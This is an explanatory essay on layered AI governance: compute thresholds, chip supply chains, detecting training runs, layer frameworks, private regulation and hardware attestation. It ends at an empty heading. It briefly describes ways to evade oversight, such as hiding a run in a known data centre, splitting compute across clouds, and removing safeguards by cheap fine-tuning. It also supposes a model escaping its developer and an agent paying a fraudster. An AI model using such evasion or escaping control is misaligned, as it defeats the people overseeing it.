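# Layered governance of AI: how strategy and law depend on physical control of computing hardware

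## AI chips, data centres and the rules that rely on them

Proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) work at different levels. Some are about what states want from the technology and what they can promise or threaten each other over it. Others are about laws, licences and treaties, and others are about physical infrastructure: the chips that AI runs on, the data centres that house them, and the electricity the data centres use.

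The dependence claim is one view of how much the first two levels rely on hardware. It holds that governments can enforce rules on advanced AI only as far as somebody can control the hardware. If this is right, a treaty does little more than state good intentions unless somebody can check it against actual chips. If it is wrong, or right only for some rules, governments that concentrate on chips may be neglecting better ways to regulate the companies that use them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue more modestly that hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, and that controlling it is only part of governing AI.

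### Training, running and counting

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. Developers set the weights through training, in which software feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this across trillions of words and word fragments (tokens). Training leaves the developer with a file. Running the model, also called inference, means loading that file onto chips and using it to answer questions.

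Training and running an AI model both take computing power, or compute. A single training run takes far more than a single answer, but answers to millions of users add up, and Sastry and colleagues report that most AI compute goes to running models. Running one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips.

The unit of account is the operation, one addition or multiplication. There are two ways to estimate how many operations went into a model, and *Training compute thresholds*, a study prepared for the European Union's AI Act, goes through both. The hardware method starts from the machines:

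operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

The other method estimates the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per weight for each token of training data, so a model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Both methods are approximate, and the European Commission's guidelines accept either one within a 30% margin of error, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Within that margin, a developer could report 8 × 10^25 operations after using slightly more than 10^26.

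The think tank IFP estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would take more than 60,000 years on an iPhone 12. Developers instead use AI chips, high-end data-centre processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best-known ones come from the American company Nvidia, whose H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. A chip of this class draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

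An AI data centre holds thousands of these chips, wired together to work on one problem. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that one of the largest, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and will cost $32 billion. Even so, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

### Who makes the chips and who owns them

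The supply chain for AI chips begins with lithography machines. To make a chip, a factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and etches the pattern into the material underneath, repeating the process layer by layer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for their finest patterns, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them.

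TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, whichever company designs them, and most of the factories it uses for them are in Taiwan. Its share is smaller across contract chipmaking as a whole, which includes every kind of chip made to order. There it took 72.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC also joins each AI processor to a special fast memory, which is the most expensive part of the finished chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of that memory.

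TSMC's customers are the chip designers, most of which own no factories. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share at about half of the units and more than 66% of the computing capacity. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. Huawei, with about 6% of the chips in 2025, now relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

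Finished chips go onto circuit boards, the boards go into servers, and the servers go into racks. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes this as the last stage before the data centre. Building servers is a more ordinary business than the earlier steps, and the companies that do it include Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn. A typical Nvidia server holds eight chips.

The buyers are at the end of the chain. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. All of them except Meta are cloud companies, which rent computing power to others, and many well-known AI developers rent the computing power they use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller cloud company, CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its from Google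 and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). So the company that trains a model, the company that owns the chips and the company that runs the data centre (the operator) may all be different.

China has a small share of the world's AI compute, but estimates vary with the method. Epoch AI attributes just over 5% to Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. According to a count based on customs records, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

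A regulator who wants to know where AI chips go can start with a handful of companies. But those companies answer to only a few governments, chiefly those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so every other state has to ask for help.

### One rule, followed through three layers

Proposals for governing AI can be sorted into three layers. The strategic layer consists of states' aims and what they can credibly promise or threaten about AI. The policy layer consists of the laws, licences, standards and agreements that govern what people may do. The physical layer consists of chips, factories, data centres and power, along with the means to observe, withhold or stop them. This division is for convenience and does not come from a founding text.

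An example shows how the layers fit together. Suppose a state wants to require a licence for training any model with more than 10^26 operations. The example is invented, but the threshold is realistic. The EU's AI Act attaches its strictest duties at 10^25, and a US executive order, since repealed, used 10^26, as the training organisation BlueDot Impact notes.

The rule's aim comes from the government's strategy. The government may fear that models above this size could help someone build a weapon, and want to review each one before it is trained. It also has to decide whether to hold its own companies to the rule if rival states do not adopt it.

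To turn the aim into a duty, a law has to specify who must apply, what they must disclose and what happens if they don't. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk outlines such a scheme. A registry would record the serial number and owner of every advanced AI chip. Anyone with a large number of chips would have to register training runs in advance, stating what they meant to train and which safety tests they would run. Penalties would range from fines to confiscation of the chips.

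The state can impose these penalties only if it finds out about the breach, a point Sastry and colleagues make about any law of this type. A whistleblower might tell the authorities, or the developer might boast about it. Hardware can also reveal a breach, but how reliably depends on how large the project has to be.

Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. Then:

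10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

One chip would need nearly 8,000 years to complete the project. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues put the power use of an eight-chip Nvidia server at 10.2 kilowatts, so the project's servers would need about 41 megawatts, not counting storage, cooling and the network between them. The developer can also use more chips to finish sooner, or fewer chips and take longer.

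| Length of run | Chips | Power for the servers | Chips at $34,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 123 MW | $3.3 billion |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 41 MW | $1.1 billion |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 20 MW | $550 million |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 10 MW | $270 million |

The assumptions matter a good deal. Halving the precision of the arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a developer who trained with 8-bit numbers could do the 90-day run on about 16,000 of the same chips. Newer chips would cut the number again. The licence threshold counts operations and takes no notice of either change. (Better algorithms also reduce the operations that a given level of ability requires, which is a separate problem for the rule.)

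### Why the project is hard to hide and the file is not

The developer needs someone to sell or rent it 32,000 chips and someone to supply 41 megawatts of power, probably a good deal more with cooling. A new site also needs land, permits and a grid connection, and its cooling equipment is visible from above. Outsiders with no legal powers already find many such sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, had covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

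But by the standards of late 2026 this is a small project. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the New Carlisle complex that Amazon runs for Anthropic, has about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, some 25 times what the 90-day run needs. If Google's holdings, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, are a quarter of the world's total, then 32,000 chips are less than 0.2% of that total. Epoch AI also warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and three of the four rows in the table fall below that line. Some data centres are underground or inside other industrial buildings, although in 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. So a project of this size is hard to hide mainly from the chip seller, the electricity company and the operator, and less hard to hide from a satellite.

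An unlicensed training run may be easier to hide in a data centre that everyone knows about. A site with 300,000 chips could use a tenth of them for the run without looking any different from outside. Once a regulator has found the building, it can tell how much training could happen there, but it needs the operator's records or some other way of looking inside to learn what the chips are doing. The operator can also stop the run most easily, since whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply.

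The Asterisk essay argues that enforcement would also have to work within weeks or months. In the 90-day case, the model would be finished before a four-month investigation ended.

At that point the thing to control is a file, and almost none of the above applies. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it requires no factory or permit and uses no noticeable power, and because the original stays in place, the owner may not know a copy exists. The developer can publish the file, or a hacker or an employee can steal it, and shutting down the data centre does not affect copies that have already left. Running one copy on three dozen chips takes about 46 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of what the training run drew.

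Even then, control of hardware still has some effect, because serving a popular model to very large numbers of people takes thousands of chips in data centres. A company that trained a model without a licence would therefore struggle to build a mass-market product on it unnoticed. A small group running one copy for its own purposes would not have this difficulty.

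## What is meant by a layer of governance

The word "layer" has at least three meanings in work on technology and law, and an argument that is valid for one can fail for another. Sorting proposals into strategic, policy and physical layers does not show which layer matters most, but other writers use the word to make stronger claims.

A layer can be a category used to describe a field. For example, an author might divide a field into hardware, software and applications to show who is active in each. Such a division may be more or less useful, but it does not imply that one layer depends on another.

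Layers can also be arranged so that the upper one works only if the lower one does. The licence for large training runs might depend on a register of chips in this way, if inspectors can find unlicensed developers only through the register.

A layer can also be one of several independent defences, each meant to catch what the others miss, like the lock, the alarm and the guard at a bank. Proposals to verify an AI treaty by six separate methods use the word in this sense.

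The difference shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose that there are three layers, that each works nine times in ten, and that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. A chain works only when every link works, and a set of defences fails only when every defence fails:

chain: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

defences: 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 99.9%

A fourth layer of the same quality would lower the chain's reliability to 66% and raise that of the defences to 99.99%, so adding more layers is good advice only for defences.

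Which layer to improve first also depends on whether the layers work as a chain or as successive defences. A given improvement does the most good at the weakest link of a chain, but at the strongest of several defences. Suppose one inspection misses half of all breaches and another misses a tenth, so that 5% get past both. Cutting the worse inspection's miss rate by five percentage points lowers that to 4.5%, while the same cut in the better inspection lowers it to 2.5%.

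Diagrams of AI usually put hardware at the bottom because software cannot run without it. This technical dependence does not show that rules about software need rules about hardware to work, and assuming that it does is probably the easiest mistake to make. Newspapers need paper, for example, but courts enforce libel law without controlling the paper mills. The claim that AI law and strategy depend on control of hardware implies that AI differs from newspapers in this respect, which requires evidence beyond the diagram.

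### Layers on the internet

Several of the AI schemes borrow from earlier descriptions of the internet. Benkler (2000), in *From Consumers to Users*, divided the information environment into physical infrastructure (wires, cable and radio spectrum), a logical layer of software, and a content layer. He worried that a bad decision at any layer could make the internet like television, with a few companies producing and everybody else watching. At the content layer, a court had stopped members of a political forum from posting copies of newspaper articles in order to criticise them. At the physical layer, cable companies forbade home customers to run their own servers or to stream more than ten minutes of video. AOL was also merging with Time Warner, which would put cable lines, internet service and a large stock of films under one owner.

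Benkler distinguishes three layers, and the argument about them is that people can publish freely only if all three allow it.

Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, contributed the idea that software can regulate what people do, as law does. Solum and Chung (2004), in *The Layers Principle*, take it from his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which says that America had exported "a First Amendment in code", because the internet carried speech regardless of what governments thought of it. Code can also be stricter than law. Film studios encrypted their DVDs, and a court banned the distribution of a program that decrypted them, even for people who only wanted to play the discs on Linux computers. Benkler imagines a ten-year-old who wants to put a film clip into a history project. An exception in copyright law would have protected her, but the encryption makes no such exception.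 A limit built into a chip could likewise block uses that the law allows.

Solum and Chung turned these ideas into a rule of thumb for lawmakers: respect the integrity of the layers. They count six, from content at the top through application, transport, internet protocol (IP) and link to the physical layer at the bottom. Numbering them from 1 to 6 gives a crude measure of how badly a rule fits its purpose:

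distance = | number of the layer with the problem − number of the layer the rule acts on |

A rule about content has a distance of zero if it acts on content and five, the worst possible, if it acts on the cable. If regulators must cross layers, they should choose the feasible rule with the smallest distance.

Engineers designed the lower layers of the internet to carry data without examining it, so a rule that acts there cannot separate the data lawmakers want to block from everything else. Such rules block too much and still miss some of their targets. A state that cuts its international link to keep out pornography also loses baseball scores and scholarly papers, and determined users still get through by satellite or telephone. Blocking a single machine's IP address is narrower, but it also blocks everything else on that machine. When Pennsylvania made the internet provider WorldCom block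 child pornography in this way, the company objected that it would have to block the addresses for all its subscribers, in every state. Some organisations tried to stop music sharing by closing about 98% of the numbered ports that programs use to communicate. This affected a lot of legitimate software, while many file-sharing programs could switch ports.

Solum and Chung want a strong presumption against crossing layers, and they reject case-by-case balancing. Any one crossing does little damage, because programmers can work around it, but many together would make the network much harder to build on. Nobody can estimate that loss in advance, just as nobody could have estimated the value of the World Wide Web before Tim Berners-Lee thought of it.

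Solum and Chung allow a compelling reason, such as a serious threat to national defence, to override their presumption against rules that cross layers. In 1999 Serbian internet users feared that the United States would cut their satellite link during NATO's bombing campaign. Cutting it would also have silenced the government's opponents, and traffic could have taken other routes. Solum and Chung still think a state at war might sometimes be justified in cutting such a link. It would first have to consider rules that cross fewer layers, and it could not reject them only because they cost more. Yoo (2013), in *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy*, is warier of writing layers into law at all, since a legal mandate could lock in current technology.

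### From cables to chips

Controlling chips to control what people do with AI looks like a clear case of what Solum and Chung warn against. The calculations in an AI chip look much the same whether the model is forecasting rain or designing a toxin. Suppose a government caps every data centre at 1,000 AI chips to stop people from designing dangerous viruses with AI. The cap would restrict a weather service that needs 5,000 chips, but not a small group with a stolen model that needs only about three dozen.

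The best reply is that many chip proposals concern the size of training runs, which depends on how much work the chips do. A threshold of 10^26 operations is defined by that work, so there is little gap between what the rule covers and what chips can measure. Enforcing it through chips also affects few bystanders, because few organisations can put 32,000 chips on one job for 90 days, and those that can are probably the developers the rule is for.

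This reply seems right, but it covers only rules about scale. A government that sets the threshold because it fears certain uses is still using size as a proxy for danger. Size becomes a worse proxy as algorithms improve, and it doesn't measure what people do with the finished file.

Solum and Chung also leave more room for chip controls than their rule of thumb suggests. They argue that blind lower layers let people invent new services without anyone's permission, but they apply this argument only to the internet's own technical layers. They regard broader schemes like Benkler's as convenient categories, whose layers nobody designed to be blind to each other. Their remaining objection concerns how well a rule fits its target, and for this they use the US Supreme Court's 1984 Sony decision. The court refused to hold the makers of video recorders liable for unauthorised copying, because the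 machines had substantial lawful uses. If nearly all uses of a device were unlawful, the objection would not apply. AI chips in general are like video recorders, in that most of what people do with them is harmless. But the objection weakens as a rule gets closer to targeting only uses such as training an unlicensed model on a cluster of 32,000 chips.

The exception for national defence helps less than it seems to, because almost any government can invoke it, not only one that fears AI-designed weapons. Solum and Chung mention Myanmar, where having an unauthorised modem or fax machine was punishable by seven to fifteen years in prison, and they admit that the regime might regard its own survival as a compelling interest. Even a government with a good case has to ask whether duties on developers or users would achieve the same aim.

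A middle course is to get information from the hardware and act somewhere else. For example, a regulator can use a register of large chip owners to decide whom to question, and the register does not stop anyone from forecasting the weather. Solum and Chung propose something similar in discussing a French court that wanted Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. The court's method relied on IP addresses, which are a poor guide to where people are. Solum and Chung suggest digital certificates in users' browsers, which would identify a visitor's country to Yahoo's auction site without changing the network. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a check on who is renting computing power and for what.

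Governing AI through hardware is harder if the chip itself has to treat different kinds of work differently, because someone then has to supply it with information about the purpose of the work. Benkler's *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) describes a related campaign to require computer makers to design machines that enforce copyright against their own users. Opponents had held it off when the book was published.

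### Where the AI schemes put hardware

Layered schemes for AI differ on whether they include hardware. *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) leaves it out. It has a social and legal layer at the top, an ethical layer in the middle, and a technical layer, made up of algorithms and data, at the bottom. Gasser and Almeida cite an earlier model of cyberspace with physical foundations at its base, but they did not carry that part over, perhaps because their examples don't require it. They ask, for instance, whether an insurer's software charges some people more because of their gender or age. An auditor could find this out from the software and its data, so control of the chips would not help.

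Gasser and Almeida call the technical layer a foundation, but the layers in their model depend only loosely on one another. They expect principles and standards for algorithms in the near term and legislation later, and lawmakers can borrow from the ethical and technical layers or from existing human rights law. In practice, the model identifies the kinds of rules that might apply. Gasser and Almeida describe it as a "helpful heuristic" and concede that the eventual shape of AI governance is still in flux.

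*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes five layers, each building on the one before: law, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and metrics, and certification. For example, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard spells out what fairness requires, a procedure sets out how to test for it, a software toolkit runs the test, and a certifier confirms the result. The foundation is therefore law. Under the dependence claim it would be hardware, which is absent from all five layers.

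Their own evidence suggests that the layers depend on one another less than they claim. They report that India has no law specifically on AI, but its telecommunications standards body has published a fairness standard, and the government is funding a tool called Nishpaksh to apply it. So standards and tools can exist without a law underneath them, but nobody is compelled to use them. In their other example, AI incident reporting, two voluntary databases collect reports under different definitions, and companies have little reason to tell outsiders about their failures.

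Agarwal and Nene concede that weak enforcement could limit the framework and that small firms may struggle to afford compliance. The five layers also include no way to find a developer who trains a model in secret, a gap that matters more for advanced AI. Certifiers examine only the systems submitted to them, and such a developer will not submit the model.

Hardware does appear, at the bottom, in the scheme of Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*. They adapt Benkler's layers to AI:

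- Infrastructure includes chips, data centres, cooling and cloud platforms, and possibly the energy supply.
- The logical layer includes AI models, software and the protocols that connect them.
- The social layer consists of people and organisations using AI applications.

Sabbah and Uziel, who work at Israel's National Digital Agency, wanted a guide to the growing number of bodies that issue AI rules and principles, so they assign each body to a layer. They also assign laws to layers. California's act on frontier AI goes in the logical layer because it mainly concerns the developers of large models, and the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk applications go in the social layer.

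The paper presents these layers as a description and invites readers to change them. It suggests changes such as adding a layer for minerals underneath the chips and another for robots and other physical systems. It also says that rules on compute can affect the other layers. But effects can travel downwards too. For example, a rule that hiring software must be fair may force a developer to change the data used to train the underlying model. Such effects show that the layers interact, but not that rules at the top need control at the bottom.

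The governance chapter of Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI safety, ethics, and society* has sections on corporate, national, international and compute governance. Compute differs in kind from the other three, because it is something that companies, states and international bodies can make rules about. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly describes three "layers of responsibility" (corporate, national and international) and discusses compute separately.

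The order of Hendrycks's sections does not show that the layers form a chain either, since the order varies between contents lists from AISES, the course that accompanies the book. Compute comes before corporate governance in an older list on the *Take Action* page, and after international governance in the current one. The term "four-layer taxonomy" comes from Clawdemy, an outside teaching site, whose *Summary* of the chapter adds that a company's promises are necessary but not sufficient because competitors can undercut them. According to Clawdemy's *Practice*, the chapter treats verification as an open research question, and a treaty can be only as effective as the verification behind it. On that reading, treaties and the monitoring of compute do form a chain, because treaties depend on the monitoring, while corporate, national and international governance could also act as defences, each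 stopping something that the others had missed.

### An agent on its owner's chips

An AI agent is software that carries out a series of tasks by itself. Suppose one company designs the chips, runs the data centres, trains the model and sells an agent that pays other firms' bills, and the agent sends a large sum to a fraudster. Such a company is plausible, since Google already has its own chips, models and applications.

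| Scheme | What it offers in this case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benkler | A warning about one owner at every layer, as with AOL and Time Warner | Who is liable for the payment |
| Solum and Chung | Regulate the application, where the harm arose | How to deal with the combined company (they set most competition issues aside) |
| Gasser and Almeida | Principles such as responsibility and explainability, which lawmakers can turn into duties | Who owns the chips, and whether it matters |
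| Sabbah and Uziel | A place in all three layers at once | Which body should act |
| Agarwal and Nene | Testing, certification and an incident report | What counts as an incident, since no agreed standard exists |
| Hendrycks | Company policy, national law, international rules and control of compute | How separate these are when the company controls the compute |

This case is difficult to map, because placing an entry in every layer does not sort it. Sabbah and Uziel recognise this problem and propose "cross-layer verticals" for agents and for training data. They also accept that no single organisation, domestic or international, can capture everything that such companies do. A map can still be useful here, since a reader may learn from it which bodies have a stake in the agent.

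Common ownership matters more for the argument about crossing layers. Solum and Chung's objection assumes that the lower layers have no information about what happens above them. But an integrated company can know which customer is running the agent, keep logs of what the agent did, and suspend that one account while the chips go on serving everybody else. A regulator could also stop the agent by ordering the data centre to shut down, but that would stop the work of thousands of other customers. The regulator can avoid this by asking the company to suspend only the one account, but then has to trust the company to do it.

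For independent defences, common ownership is simply bad. Take three checks on the agent: the company's safety review, the application's logs and the data centre's monitoring. Suppose again that each misses a tenth of the problems. If the checks are independent, 0.1% of problems get past all of them. Now suppose that the same managers control all three, and that in 5% of cases they would rather hide the problem:

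0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%

About fifty times as many problems get through, although no check has become worse at its ordinary work. The 5% is made up, but even 1% would give a total of 1.1%, eleven times the original figure. Renting computing power restores some of the separation, because Google and Amazon can at least see how much Anthropic uses in their data centres. But Anthropic is also a large customer, so they may be reluctant to report its use.

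Dealing with the misdirected payment does not require control of the chips. The company has a name, an address and a bank account, so a court can order it to compensate the customer without knowing which data centre the agent ran in. It is much less clear what a court could do about a developer who is abroad or unidentified.

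## Whether law depends on control of hardware

If a court cannot identify a developer, it needs some trail to follow, and a large order of chips is an obvious one. The dependence claim turns this into a general argument about law:

1. A rule binds people only if somebody can notice breaches and then stop or punish them.
2. Data, algorithms and model weights are easy to copy, and it is hard to keep people from using them.
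3. Compute is easier to detect, to count and to withhold, and only a few companies make the chips.
4. So governments can enforce rules on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) only as far as they control compute.

Sastry and colleagues defend something close to the first three steps, but the conclusion goes further and needs an extra argument. Even if compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to control, governments enforce many rules on companies without controlling what those companies buy.

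### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

People who say that AI law depends on hardware may mean different things. None of the main writers discussed here believes that a government which controlled chips would need little else, which is one possible meaning. Sastry and colleagues write that enforcement built into hardware needs traditional enforcement, such as civil and criminal penalties, alongside it.

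A more plausible version of the claim is that law requires control of hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closest to this view. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, divides AI governance into layers of hardware, software, institutions and legal liability, and argues that no single layer is enough. But Gomes also argues that without checks in the hardware, the other layers rest on "an unverifiable foundation".

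Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that law depends on hardware control only for certain tasks. An exporting government cannot tell from its own rules what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, and rival states cannot confirm each other's reports of training runs. Ansari thinks that monitoring how chips are used and verifying these reports both require hardware mechanisms, many of which do not yet exist in usable form.

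Sastry and colleagues argue that control of compute is helpful, perhaps very helpful, but say their case does not show that it is necessary for preventing major harms. Their paper has 19 authors, who disagree about which of its proposals would be desirable.

Whether control of hardware is necessary also depends on how completely a rule must be enforced. Laws against burglary do some good even though many burglars get away, but a rule meant to stop anyone from building a model that could help kill millions has failed if even one developer evades it. Supporters of such a rule therefore have more reason to want control of the chips.

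### Testing the steps

Rules need some form of enforcement, almost by definition, but that does not settle who detects a breach. Employees, customers and auditors see things that no register of chips records. A whistleblower, for example, can report a skipped safety test, which would not show up as unusual compute use. Employees sometimes stop projects too. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US defence contract, after its staff protested, an example that Sastry and colleagues mention in passing.

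Detection need not be reliable, either, if the penalty is large. For a company that simply weighs costs against benefits:

expected penalty = chance of detection × the smaller of the fine and what the company can lose

If a developer saves $20 million by skipping a required test and the fine is $1 billion, a 2% chance of detection is enough to cancel the gain. But a start-up worth $10 million can lose no more than that, so it would still gain from skipping the test even if detection were certain. The expected penalty is also low for a foreign group with no assets that a court can seize. In such cases the state has to prevent the breach, for example by withholding chips. Prevention also matters more when the harm would be too great for any fine to compensate for.

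The claim about copying is right for some files and misleading for others. Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other ingredients of AI and the finished model on four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
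| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute scores best, as it must if law depends on control of hardware. But a trained model also scores high on having few suppliers, because only tens of organisations work at the frontier, few enough for a government to write to them directly.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic responded by removing both models for all users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog concludes that the government had in effect withdrawn a technology worldwide by letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was the first time US export controls had covered AI models and access to them.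 Two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026).

Anthropic could withdraw the models only because they ran on computers it had access to. Treating this as evidence that law depends on "control of hardware" stretches the term to include any company that can close a customer's account, and by that standard the rules on online banking depend on hardware too. The Commerce Department needed a legal basis but did not need to know where any of the chips were. It is still unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

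The order would have been useless against a model whose weights were already public, because the developer would have had no accounts to close. The claim about copying holds in such cases. Sastry and colleagues compare them to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, and Gomes compares them to the failed export limits on strong encryption in the 1990s.

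The properties of compute are the best supported part of the argument. A chip cannot do two people's calculations at full speed at once, so hackers who steal computing time take it from somebody, who can notice and expel them. But a developer can make its computing harder to count by dividing it among cloud companies. If five companies each handle an equal share of a training run of 10^26 operations, each sees only 2 × 10^25. Ansari notes that cloud companies already keep billing records detailed enough to be useful to a regulator, but each company has only its own. A law could make them pool these records, which would help with rented chips but not with chips the developer owns.

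The conclusion follows from these properties only if other methods fail, which Sastry and colleagues try to show for the most severe risks. In most industries the law concentrates on harmful uses of a product, but they argue that this would not be enough for AI, for two reasons. First, regulators cannot find every copy of a model, since running one copy takes little compute. Second, some harms spread far beyond the place where the model runs. Somebody could use a single copy to design a pathogen and then send the design anywhere, and a future model might escape from a company that had used it only internally.

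They conclude that regulators have to monitor development too, and that compute is probably the most practical thing to monitor. They draw a comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. This is a good argument for tracking large amounts of compute, but a weaker argument that nothing else would work, because regulators can also monitor the developers.

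### Certifying the company

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) builds a scheme on that alternative. Ball says governing often means giving people reasons to comply, such as fines and damages if they don't, and legal protection or easier access to markets if they do. Frontier developers are few and easy to find, so he would regulate the companies rather than the chips. He also thinks regulating individual models works poorly, because developers change them almost weekly. Many thresholds would have missed the early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability in a later stage of training.

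The scheme would work as follows:

- A government commission licenses several private regulators, which have to show that they are independent of the industry.
- A developer can choose to join one of them. The regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
- While certified, the developer is immune from tort claims (civil suits for injury or loss) over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
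- If a regulator ignores breaches, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified loses the immunity.

The last provision gives developers a reason to avoid a regulator known for being lenient, since they could lose their own protection after a disaster involving another of its clients. It may also make the commission reluctant to revoke the licence of a regulator that had certified most of the industry, because doing so would expose all of those developers to lawsuits at once.

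Ball accepts that frontier AI requires frontier compute, and he thinks US export controls on chips have worked reasonably well so far. He objects to using chips to enforce domestic rules. Governments have mostly used control of compute to deny it to adversaries, and he thinks it would be senseless to deny it to their own economies. Chips that inspected their users' work would create a security hole in every AI data centre, and perhaps a back door for government surveillance. He cites Chinese hackers who got into US telecommunications networks at least partly through access that the law required for wiretaps. Users might also move to hardware outside the system. He does see a use for data-centre-level bargains, such as easier permits in return for strict cybersecurity.

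How many developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. A company with a 1% chance each year of a $2 billion judgment gains about $20 million a year from the immunity. At the same odds, a start-up with $10 million to lose gains at most $100,000, which may not cover the cost of an audit. So the scheme suits large companies but is weak against the same offenders that fines fail to deter. Ball would probably accept this, since he wants "a modicum of order" and says absolute control of AI development is unachievable.

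Annual audits are also slow for this industry. A developer could finish four consecutive 90-day training runs between audits. The auditor could ask to see the computing bills, but would have to know which cloud companies to ask. Ball expects private regulators to develop automated monitoring, which would help, but only with developers that had joined.

### An unverifiable foundation

Gomes would say that Ball's auditor has a more basic problem, because an auditor who tests a model in the developer's offices has no proof that the model running elsewhere is the same one. Users can remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training, known as fine-tuning. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples were enough, at a cost of less than $0.20. It also worked on a closed model, because the developer let customers fine-tune it. Keeping weights secret therefore does not solve the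 problem, and Gomes concludes that control has to move down to the chips, which could produce signed statements, called attestations, about what they had run.

The starting rules that Gomes proposes do not fit this diagnosis very well. They would make chips produce a signed record of every training run above some threshold, well below the size of frontier runs. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on ten examples of 500 tokens each, five times over, takes

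6 × 70 billion × 25,000 ≈ 10^16 operations

A single H100 at 40% of its top speed would finish the job in about 26 seconds. Even a threshold as low as 10^20 operations would be 10,000 times too high to catch it. Gomes also suggests capping the work that chips can do without attestation, but a cap low enough to prevent 26 seconds of work would prevent nearly all other work too. People can also already run and modify smaller models on consumer hardware. The two other starting rules, a ban on unauthorised copies of the most capable models and regular compliance reports from chips, would help more with large deployments in data centres.

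Calling the other layers "unverifiable" is also too strong. Auditors verify many things about companies from documents, tests and interviews, and an incident report can be true whether or not a chip has signed it. The word does fit one kind of claim, that only a particular, unmodified model ran on a particular set of machines, because a suspicious outsider has few ways to check this without evidence from the hardware.

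Gomes and Ball disagree less than they might seem to. Gomes would rely heavily on liability to govern commercial companies, and points to the EU's revised product liability rules, which treat commercially supplied software as a product and can make a company liable for defects in a product it substantially modifies. Gomes also shares some of Ball's fears about built-in controls, and would require several parties to agree before anyone could activate one.

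### Three rules in practice

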